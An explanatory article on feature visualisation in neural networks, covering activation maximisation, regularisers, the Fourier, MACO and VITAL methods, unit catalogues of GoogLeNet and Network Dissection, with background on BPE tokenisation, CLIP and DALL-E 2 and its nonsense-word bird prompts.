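# Feature visualisation in neural networks and the nonsense words that made DALL-E 2 draw birds and insects

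## Classifiers, image generators and how to work backwards from them

Feature visualisation is a set of methods for finding out what a trained neural network responds to. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic elements. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts through small corrections over a very large number of examples. No programmer decides what each element is for, so researchers have to study the finished network to find out. In feature visualisation, a researcher picks some part of the network and then finds or builds images that make that part respond strongly. This reverses the usual process of giving the network an image and reading its answer.

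Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the letter string "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which they could not trace to any language, made the image generator DALL-E 2 draw birds.

Both cases raise the question of which inputs make a chosen part of a trained network respond, and whether knowing those inputs tells us what the network has learned. Finding the inputs often takes only computing time, but how much we can learn from them is far less clear. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a network in which the photographs that most excite one part all show a dog with a tennis ball. We can't tell from the photographs alone whether the network is responding to the dog, the ball or the two together.

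### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The picture is a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for colour and brightness. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple rule to each sum (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer.

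Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional, which means that a layer slides small filters across the image. A filter is a small grid of weights, which the layer uses to compute the same weighted sum at every position. One filter's outputs across the whole image make up a channel, and a neuron computes a single output at a single position. "Unit" can mean either a neuron or a channel, and a unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Because a channel has many outputs, researchers usually use their sum or average as its activation.

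Layers near the input tend to respond to edges and simple textures, later layers to more complex patterns, and the last convolutional layers to objects or parts of objects. Much of the early work used the classifier Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), which, according to *Learned Features*, has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers.

The top of the stack gives one raw score per class, called a logit. A formula named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

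$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and the sum runs over every class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suggest thinking of a logit as the evidence for a class, and of the probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence. The probability of a class can therefore rise because its own logit went up or because the others went down. Softmax also makes the probabilities add up to 1 even when the picture shows none of the listed classes.

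Working backwards depends on gradients. The gradient of an activation with respect to the input has one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the activation would change if that value alone went up slightly. For example, a toy unit that reads two pixels and outputs $2x_1 - 3x_2$ has the gradient $(2, -3)$, so its activation rises when the first pixel gets brighter or the second gets darker. If both pixels start at 1, the activation is −1. Adding a tenth of the gradient moves the pixels to 1.2 and 0.7, and the activation rises to 0.3. A real network isn't a single weighted sum, so its gradient differs from image to image, and each step has to be small, with the gradient recalculated before the next. Repeating these steps on an image is, in outline, the method called activation maximisation.

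Like training, feature visualisation uses gradients, but it uses them to change the image instead of the network's weights, which stay fixed.

### Splitting a caption into tokens

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, generates a picture from a caption. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built. The system first has to convert the text into numbers. The obvious way is to number the words in a list, but no list can include every word. Translation systems of the mid-2010s typically listed 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a separate method, such as a dictionary, to handle the rest.

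Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, got round this by adapting byte-pair encoding, a data compression technique from 1994. Their method splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. It starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It then repeats the count and merge until it has made a set number of merges.

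Hugging Face's tutorial *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through a small example. The text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The letters u and g appear together 20 times, more than any other pair, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The next most frequent pair is u and n, with 16 occurrences, which gives "un". The pair h and "ug" is next, with 15, which gives "hug".

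The rare word "unhug" doesn't appear in the text. It starts as five letters, u-n-h-u-g, and the rules apply in the order in which the procedure learned them. The first rule joins the final u and g, the second joins the opening u and n, and the third joins h to "ug", leaving two tokens, "un" and "hug".

That split is sensible, as the method was intended to produce. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words from their German training text and found that most could be translated from smaller parts: 56 were compounds, 21 were names and 5 were ordinary words with a regular ending. A network that has learned something about the parts has a fair chance of handling a word it has never seen. But the counting procedure doesn't take meaning into account. It splits a string that belongs to no language by the same rules, and some of the resulting pieces may also occur in real words.

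The miniature example still can't encode every word. "Mug" contains an m, which appears in none of the five words, so the m is replaced with a special marker for "unknown". Later systems avoided this problem by starting from bytes, the 256 values computers use to store text, instead of letters. OpenAI did this in the tokeniser it published for CLIP, the model that DALL-E 2 uses to read captions. The code, which OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer* copies, changes the text to lower case and separates words from digits and punctuation. It then turns each word into bytes and applies nearly 49,000 merge rules. The vocabulary has no entry for unknown words because it includes all 256 bytes, so any word can be split into single bytes if necessary.

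### CLIP and its embeddings

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Text and image embeddings share the same space, so a text can be near to or far from an image. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

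Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. In each round of training, the networks received 32,768 images and their texts, which can be paired in about a billion ways, with one correct text for each image. Training adjusted the weights to raise the cosine similarity of the correct pairs and lower that of all the others. A token comes to affect the embedding in whatever way helped to match texts with images, without the procedure ever defining a word.

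The text network processes the tokens in order, with a start marker before them and an end marker after. It converts its top layer's activations at the end marker into the embedding, so a caption of any permitted length becomes a single list of numbers.

An example in the documentation for OpenAI's published *CLIP* code shows how softmax can turn a small difference in similarity into near certainty. It compares one image with three texts, "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and gives them probabilities of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. The probabilities imply that "a diagram" scored about 5.5 logits higher than "a dog". The logits are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, so the difference in cosine similarity was only about 0.055. The three probabilities would add up to 1 even if none of the texts described the image.

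### From an embedding to a picture

For DALL-E 2, Ramesh and colleagues trained a larger CLIP on roughly 650 million images, with embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The rest of the system does the reverse of CLIP's image half, producing a picture to match an image embedding.

1. The tokeniser splits the caption into tokens.
2. CLIP's text encoder turns the tokens into a text embedding.
3. A network called the prior produces an image embedding, meaning one that a picture with this caption might plausibly have.
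4. A second network, the decoder, draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels to fit that image embedding.
5. Two further networks enlarge the picture, first to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

Because texts and images already share a space, one can skip the third step, the prior, and feed the text embedding straight to the decoder. The pictures are reasonable but worse. Ramesh and colleagues compared the two routes in a test with small models, using FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The score was 7.99 with the prior and 16.55 without it. The prior also takes the caption's tokens as input, so a word can affect the picture without going through the CLIP text embedding. That complicates any attempt to explain a strange result by CLIP alone.

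The decoder works by diffusion. During training it receives real pictures with random noise added, from a faint speckle up to complete static, and its weights change so that it gets better at removing the noise. To make a new picture, the decoder starts from pure static and removes a little of the noise at a time, over 250 steps in the version the paper describes. The image embedding is an extra input at every step and steers each correction towards pictures with a similar embedding.

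The system also strengthens that tilt. The researchers blanked out the embedding for a tenth of the training examples, so the decoder also learned to remove noise without it. At each step of drawing, the system can then compare the corrections it gets with and without the embedding, and exaggerate the difference. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes the pictures look better. The two networks that enlarge the picture are also diffusion models, but they never receive the caption, so the 64-pixel stage largely determines what the picture shows.

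A number called the seed determines the random starting static. The same caption, seed and settings reproduce the same picture, and changing the seed changes the picture. Ramesh and colleagues hold the seed fixed when they want to see the effect of changing something else. A single picture is therefore weak evidence of what a string "means" to the system, since another seed might produce a different subject. It is more useful to measure how often birds appear across many seeds.

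The version that the public used differed slightly from the one in the paper. It had networks of similar size, but OpenAI modified their design, trained them for longer and filtered the training images for quality and safety. The step counts above may not apply to it exactly.

No step in this chain can reject a word as unknown. The tokeniser splits any string, the text encoder gives an embedding for any sequence of tokens, and the prior and the decoder turn any embedding into a picture. A content filter in front of the model may block a request, but the model itself cannot. It would therefore have produced a picture for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" in any case, but this doesn't explain why the pictures kept showing birds.

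### Inputs that mean little to people

An image built by following gradients, with nothing to keep it natural, usually looks like coloured noise to a person but activates its unit very strongly. Similarly, a nonsense string that looks like a typing accident has a definite embedding and produces a recognisable kind of picture. Both inputs mean little to people but have a definite effect on a model, and both may be related to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network respond in a way that people would find wrong. Olah and colleagues regard the noisy images as close relatives of adversarial examples, and Daras and Dimakis conjecture that their strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder.

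Researchers find the inputs differently in the two cases. A pixel can get slightly brighter, so researchers can follow a gradient from one image to a better one. Letters have no values in between, so a gradient can't guide the search in the same way. Daras and Dimakis also had no access to the model's internals, so they could only type captions and look at the images it returned.

Even a clear response can be a poor guide to what a network has encoded. Ramesh and colleagues photographed a green apple with a label reading "iPod" stuck on it. CLIP, choosing between three texts, gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. When the DALL-E 2 decoder was given CLIP's embedding of the same photograph, it mostly drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding clearly contained information about the apple that was barely reflected in the probabilities.

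Researchers have several kinds of evidence on how far such inputs can be trusted. They have inspected trained networks unit by unit, tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do, and altered networks to see whether the pictures stayed accurate. They have also proved mathematically what follows from knowing only a unit's strongest input. For text, the first evidence was Daras and Dimakis's case report on a few strings. Later experimenters ran many nonsense words and counted the results.

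## Building an image that excites a chosen part of a network

Activation maximisation usually starts from random noise. Written as an optimisation problem, its aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ f(x) - R(x) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit, and $R(x)$ is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural in some respect. The search repeats one step:

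$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} - \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t} \right)$$

The step size $\epsilon$ is small, and the search stops after a set number of steps or once the activation is high enough. In a deep network, the search may end at a local peak, where no small change to the image raises the activation but a quite different image would.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Rather than using a penalty, they rescaled the image after every step so that its norm, the overall size of its pixel values, stayed the same. Without some limit, the activation of a unit that computes a weighted sum can keep growing as the pixel values grow. With the norm fixed, the image that most activates a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of the unit's weights.

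They tested small networks on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on photographic patches of 12 by 12. For each unit they started from nine random images, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, since a unit in the third layer could easily have had many separate peaks. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer agreed.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised a class's logit minus a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values (an L2 penalty), and got pictures in which people could make out parts of the object. The basic step has hardly changed since, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes it as plain gradient ascent on the pixels. Most later work has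 been on choosing $f$ and, above all, $R$.

### Choosing what to maximise

$f$ can be any number that a network computes, as long as it has a gradient. The usual choices are a neuron, a channel, a whole layer, a class's logit or its probability. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from channels. For a whole layer, $f$ is the sum of its squared activations.

The whole-layer target produced the pictures known as DeepDream. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), started from an ordinary photograph and strengthened whatever a chosen layer already responded to in it. Squaring the activations gives the largest push to those that are already large. If part of a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, the first step makes the cloud a little more like a bird, which raises those activations and makes the next step stronger. After enough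 steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky. The network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals, so it mostly produced animals. Layers near the input produced only strokes and simple ornamental patterns.

A target can also be a direction across many units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the cosine similarity between a layer's activations and a direction that represents a concept such as "boat". *SALVE* (2025) maximises single features of a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large set. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose early layers produce pictures much like those from classifiers.

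When the target is a class, researchers have usually found that maximising its logit gives better pictures than maximising its probability. Simonyan and colleagues tried both, and the object hardly showed when they used the probability. Their explanation was that a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. Suppose two classes have logits 2 and 0, so the first has a probability of 0.88. Pushing the second logit down to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.98, though the image contains no more evidence for that class than before.

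There is a rival explanation, which is that the softmax formula makes the search itself harder. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write out the gradient of a probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x} \right)$$

With 1,000 classes and a noisy starting image, the factor $p_k$ in front may be around 0.001, which leaves the gradient close to zero. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes that factor but keeps the competition between classes, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it works well.

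Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, however, report in *Feature Visualization* that an equivalent trick worked no better for them than raw probabilities. The regulariser may explain the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues report success with a strong learned model of natural images, and Olah and his co-authors also say that such a model makes probabilities a good target. *DEXTER* (2025), which uses Stable Diffusion to keep its images natural, maximises the logarithm of the probability for classes and the plain activation for inner units.

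An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" tends to raise the logit for "impala" as well, sometimes by more, because the two antelopes look alike. The image may therefore not show what distinguishes a hartebeest.

### Why the result looks like noise

A search without a regulariser produces fine speckle. Nguyen and colleagues show an example that their network classifies as a bell pepper. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit really detects usually appears too, but the speckle dominates.

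Part of the cause is how networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Many layers move their filters two pixels at a time instead of one. A filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every other pixel twice and the pixels between once. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, the pixels covered twice tend to get larger changes than their neighbours, and over several layers these differences build up into a checkerboard. Pooling, which keeps the largest or the average value in each small block, has a similar effect. Olah and his co-authors don't think this is the full explanation.

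The most direct remedy is to penalise fine detail. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Some researchers instead blur the image slightly at every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers and produced clearer pictures than earlier work.

An image of just two pixels is enough to show what smoothing does. Let their values be $a$ and $b$, measured from mid-grey, so that a negative value is darker. One unit computes $3a - 3b$, which makes it a tiny edge detector: it responds when the first pixel is bright and the second dark. The penalty has one part for extreme values and one for differences between neighbours, and $m$ sets the strength of the smoothing. The quantity to maximise is

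$$3a - 3b - 0.5(a^2 + b^2) - m(a-b)^2$$

Both pixels start at 0, with no smoothing ($m = 0$) and a step size of 0.1. The gradient is $(3, -3)$, so the first step moves the pixels to 0.3 and −0.3. The penalty on extreme values then reduces the gradient to $(2.7, -2.7)$, and the second step moves the pixels to 0.57 and −0.57. The steps continue to shrink as the pixels approach 3 and −3.

With smoothing, the optimum is where both derivatives are zero:

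$$3 - a - 2m(a-b) = 0 \qquad\qquad -3 - b + 2m(a-b) = 0$$

Adding the two equations gives $b = -a$, and putting that into the first gives $a = 3/(1+4m)$. At $m = 1$ the pixels are 0.6 and −0.6, which form the same edge with a fifth of the contrast. The activation is 3.6 instead of 18.

A unit that computes $3a + 3b$ responds to overall brightness. Its best image has both pixels at 3 whatever the value of $m$, because equal pixels incur no smoothness penalty. With $m = 1$, this unit's image is a strong bright patch while the other unit's is a faint edge, although their weights are the same size. The penalty applies to any sharp difference, including an edge that the unit does detect. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image but mostly spares its strong edges, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

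### Random shifts, learned priors and Fourier coordinates

Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image by a small random amount before each step works surprisingly well, because a pattern then survives only if it still activates the unit afterwards. This removes speckle that depends on exact pixel positions and leaves patterns such as eyes or wheels. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

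Smoothing and shifting only improve the picture locally. A picture for "bell pepper" may have pieces of shiny green skin scattered across it but no whole pepper. This may be because adding another patch of skin easily raises the score, or because the network never learned the overall shape. The picture alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Learned priors deal with this by using a second network that already produces natural-looking images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into a picture $G(h)$. The search changes $h$ instead of the pixels to maximise $f(G(h)) - R(h)$. Each step changes many pixels together, so whole objects appear in realistic colours. These were the most lifelike results of their time, but a lifelike detail may come from the generator rather than the network under study.

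Olah and his co-authors wanted good pictures without a generator. Their main technical contribution in *Feature Visualization* was to change the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones (low frequencies) to very fine ones (high frequencies), and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so pixel values are strongly correlated, but the strengths of the waves are not. The researchers ran gradient ascent on the waves, after rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy in natural images. Red, green and blue also rise and fall together in photographs, so the researchers measured that correlation in the training images and used it to define colour coordinates that vary independently.

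The two-pixel image has only two waves, the sum $a + b$ and the difference $a - b$. The rescaling makes the search move more slowly along the difference. For the edge detector with $m = 0$, the pixels would still reach 3 and −3, but later, because new coordinates don't change the objective. In a deep network, however, the objective has many local peaks, and the route affects which one the search reaches. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether their coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a regulariser. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving for as long as they ran it, which suggests that the coordinates only speed up the search. But with every other regulariser off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the fine noise.

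### Getting more than one picture of a unit

A single picture may show only one of the things that activate a unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) addresses this by grouping the training images and starting a separate search from the average of each group. *Feature Visualization* uses a simpler method, building several pictures at once and adding a diversity term that rewards differences between them.

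The comparison uses a table of numbers called a Gram matrix. For picture $a$, the entry of the table $G_a$ for two channels is the product of their activations, summed over all positions. It records which channels are active together and ignores where in the picture this happens. The diversity term is

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b) \rVert}$$

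where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a table out as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two pictures' tables, and the minus sign means that pictures with similar tables lower the total.

For one unit, the ordinary method gave what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The diversity term gave several pictures, some without eyes and one with its edges curving the other way, but all had the texture of fur. This suggested that the unit responded to fur texture. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon with fur-like colour and texture.

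Optimising the pictures to differ from one another can also add content unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no one has a principled way to decide how different two pictures should be.

### Fixing the strengths of the waves: MACO

The Fourier method worked on the networks of 2017 but fails on many later ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues looked for the reason in a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. They made ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes and averaged the strengths of the waves in them. The fine waves were far stronger than in real photographs. They did not find this excess in older networks.

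Their method, MACO, takes the choice of strengths away from the search. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of real photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\, e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. MACO fixes the magnitudes because, in experiments, people's recognition of objects depended much more on phase than on magnitude. It has no penalty to tune and needs only random crops and a little added noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to visualise the units that contributed to a classifier's decision.

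Fel and colleagues tested pictures made from one network on six others. When the pictures came from a ResNet, a deep convolutional classifier, the six assigned the intended class to 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures and 20% to 64% of the Fourier ones. In a study, 174 participants also predicted the networks' behaviour better with MACO pictures than with Fourier ones.

In another test, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, ending with the crops and the noise. The average logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7 and the pictures moved further from real images of their class, so the more natural pictures excited their target less.

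### Matching real activations: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image whose activations in each channel have the same distribution of values as those of real reference images. This replaces the goal of maximising activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of it. For an inner unit, they are the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate the unit most.

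They compare the two spreads with a sort-matching loss. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 0, 4 and 3 at four positions in the new image, and that in the reference images its sorted values average 0, 0, 1 and 6. The method gives the largest reference value to the position with the largest activation, the next largest to the next, and so on. The targets are then 6, 0, 1 and 0, and the loss is the mean squared difference:

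$$\frac{(5-6)^2 + (0-0)^2 + (4-1)^2 + (3-0)^2}{4} = 4.75$$

Most of the loss comes from the last two positions. The new image activates the channel strongly in three places, while real images do so in only one, so the search weakens the extra copies. This is how VITAL avoids filling the image with repeated eyes or pepper skin.

For inner units, matching with the plain loss would also reproduce irrelevant parts of the photographs, such as the grass in photographs that activate a "beak" unit. The researchers therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the unit's response, before they compare the distributions.

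They tested class pictures from a network called ResNet50 in several ways. The table includes DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of activations. As before, a lower FID is better.

| Pictures | Share that ResNet50 classifies correctly | Share that CLIP classifies correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69% | – |
| Fourier method | 21% | 7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 361 |
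| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 59 |

CLIP provides the most informative test here because it was not used to make the pictures, and it recognised VITAL's almost as often as real photographs. MACO's low scores are harder to interpret. They are far below those that Fel and colleagues reported, although the networks and tests differ, and the share that ResNet50 classified correctly fell to 2% at a higher resolution. Such scores evidently depend heavily on the settings.

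Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well a picture fitted a class name, rate how well a picture of an inner unit matched the patches that activate it most, and describe a picture in their own words. VITAL received roughly ten times as many high ratings as the other methods. Descriptions of its pictures were also closer to the true class, by more than 0.2 in median similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

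These results show that people can recognise VITAL's pictures, but not that the pictures are faithful to the network. VITAL builds a picture from photographs of a class, without using the class's logit in the loss, and the study then checks whether people see the class. A second study, with 42 people, comes closer to testing the network's behaviour, because participants had to choose which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. For inner units they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method, a much smaller advantage for VITAL than in the ratings.

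For 90 inner units, the researchers also compared the activations from generated pictures with those from the 50 real images that excite each unit most. On a measure where 0.5 means no difference, VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The Fourier method and MACO are designed to maximise activation, but their pictures excited the units less than the real images did, so their constraints or settings must have kept them well short of the highest activation possible.

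### Sampling from natural images

An image can also fail by exciting its target far too much. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied gradient ascent to a network that predicts activity in the human brain. The predicted response of a face-selective area was about four times as high for their images as for a natural photograph of a face. Such exaggerated images may be a poor guide to what normally activates the area.

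Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore replace the single best image with a whole distribution. They begin with the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$, and look for a new distribution in which the feature's average activation reaches a chosen level. Many distributions would do. They take the one that differs least from $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and prove that it has the form

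$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $s(x)$ is the activation, $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations 0, 1 and 2. If $e^\beta$ is 10, the weights become 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 32%, 32% and 36%. The average activation rises from 0.11 to about 1.04. Rare images that excite the feature have become common, but the ordinary ones haven't disappeared. By contrast, keeping only the images above a threshold tends to select many that barely pass it, and a small change in the threshold can change which images those are.

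To draw samples from $q$, the researchers use a diffusion model, the same kind of noise-removing network as DALL-E 2's decoder. At each step the model estimates the finished picture, and the program computes the feature's activation on that estimate and shifts the image along the gradient. They tested this on 100 sparse features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, after tuning each method to reach a similar activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures shared a meaning, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model with text prompts. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts can produce only what words can describe, and that many inner features have no good description in words. The gap is large, but with only four raters this is a pilot study.

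### Whether a picture shows the network or the prior

All these methods improve the pictures by adding assumptions about what images look like. Researchers judge those assumptions largely by whether the pictures look sensible, so a sceptic could say that the pictures reflect the assumptions.

The mathematics partly supports the worry. Maximising $f(x) - R(x)$ gives the same image as maximising $e^{f(x)} \times e^{-R(x)}$, and the second factor acts as a prior, which describes how probable each image is before the network is taken into account. With an L2 penalty, for example, the prior is a bell curve centred on a plain image. So every regulariser is a prior, whether or not its designer thinks of it as one, and the picture always depends on both the network and the regulariser.

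But priors differ in what they can add to an image. A smoothness penalty can weaken an edge, as in the two-pixel example, but it contains no information about objects. When Mordvintsev and colleagues made pictures for "dumbbell", every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They suspected that the network had never received a photograph of a dumbbell without one. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), pictures for "llama" contained the diamond pattern of wire fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas. The regulariser could not have drawn the arms or the fences, so both are good evidence about the network.

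A generator trained on photographs could have drawn either of them, so the objection is serious when the prior is this strong. Nguyen and colleagues partly tested it. They trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then used a generator trained on normal photographs to make pictures of the classifier's units. The pictures came out in the swapped colours, so the generator had not imposed its own, but the test doesn't rule out that it supplies shapes or backgrounds.

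The evidence for VITAL is less favourable, because its pictures depend on the reference photographs as well as on the network. Görgün and colleagues kept the network the same and contaminated the references with 5, 10 and then 20 images from other classes. The share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%, while ResNet50 still classified nearly all of them correctly. In another test, they added relevance scores to the method for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The plain version had drawn a whole mushroom, but the new picture showed mainly the cap and the colour of its spores. If the relevance scores are right, the stem had appeared because photographs of mushrooms have stems, and the network made little use of it. They describe this as a trade-off between pictures that people understand and pictures that are faithful to the network.

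A prior can also hide what a network has learned. Fel and colleagues note that revealing a false cue the network relies on may require an image unlike any natural photograph, which MACO's fixed magnitudes would exclude. Zhou and colleagues accept that their natural-image prior has the same limitation.

The best protection is to treat a generated picture as a hypothesis and test it on inputs made without the prior. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to search for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. The generator might have been bad at drawing birds, so they used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph of one on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird.

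## What inspection of trained networks has found

A simple way to check a generated picture is to compare it with real photographs that activate the same unit. A program runs a large collection of images through the network, records the unit's activation for each one and sorts the images by activation. Researchers call the highest-ranked images dataset examples. The method uses no optimisation or regulariser, so nothing in the images can come from a prior.

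### Photographs and generated pictures

The drawback of photographs is that they show the cause of an activation together with whatever usually accompanies it. For example, if nearly all the training photographs of dumbbells included a weightlifter's arm, the photographs with the highest scores for "dumbbell" would contain arms whether or not the network used them. The dumbbells in pictures generated from noise had arms attached because adding the arms raised the score. These pictures therefore exposed a mistaken association that photographs would probably have hidden.

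Mordvintsev and colleagues proposed using pictures this way to catch faults in training. A network should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its colour doesn't matter, and a picture can show that the network has learned something else. But the picture doesn't show how much the fault matters. The network may still have recognised a dumbbell lying on the floor, and their blog post doesn't report testing this.

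Generated pictures have a different weakness, as they usually show only what activates a unit most strongly. *Feature Visualization* points out that researchers can sample photographs at every level of activation to find what activates a unit moderately or hardly at all. Most cataloguers therefore use both generated pictures and photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) consider the combination strong evidence, because the generated picture shows what causes the unit to activate and the photographs may reveal a second kind of input that also activates it.

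### From edges to animal heads in GoogLeNet

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, catalogued the 1,056 units nearest the input of GoogLeNet. They used generated pictures, dataset examples and the weights connecting each unit to the layers before and after it. Most units in the first layer detect an edge at a particular angle or a contrast between two colours. Some units in the second layer respond to an edge whichever side is darker, because they combine first-layer units that detect the same edge with light and dark reversed. About a quarter of the third layer's units detect lines, and others detect corners or tiny curves. The fourth layer has units that detect small circles, triangles and the absence of colour. The fifth has units that detect object boundaries, fur that parts in a certain direction and, crudely, very small heads.

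*Feature Visualization — Appendix* covers the later layers, named 4a to 5b. Units for dog eyes and bookshelves appear in 4a, wheels and palm trees in 4c, and dog snouts and snake heads in 4d. Many units in 4e distinguish particular animal species. But later units are not always easier to interpret. From 4d onwards, some respond to several unrelated things, such as one in 4e that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. In 5b, most of the visualisations are collages that make no sense to people.

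### Scoring units against labelled regions

People named the units in these catalogues by eye. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that judgement with a score. Its dataset, Broden, combines several collections of photographs whose contents people had outlined and named. It covers more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.

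For each unit, the program first finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of each photograph and marks the area above the threshold. Finally, it compares the marked area with the area that people labelled as, say, "cat". The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is called intersection over union:

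$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the marked area in photograph $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the labelled area, and the sums run over the photographs. The score is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if it scores above 0.04, and it is labelled with its highest-scoring concept.

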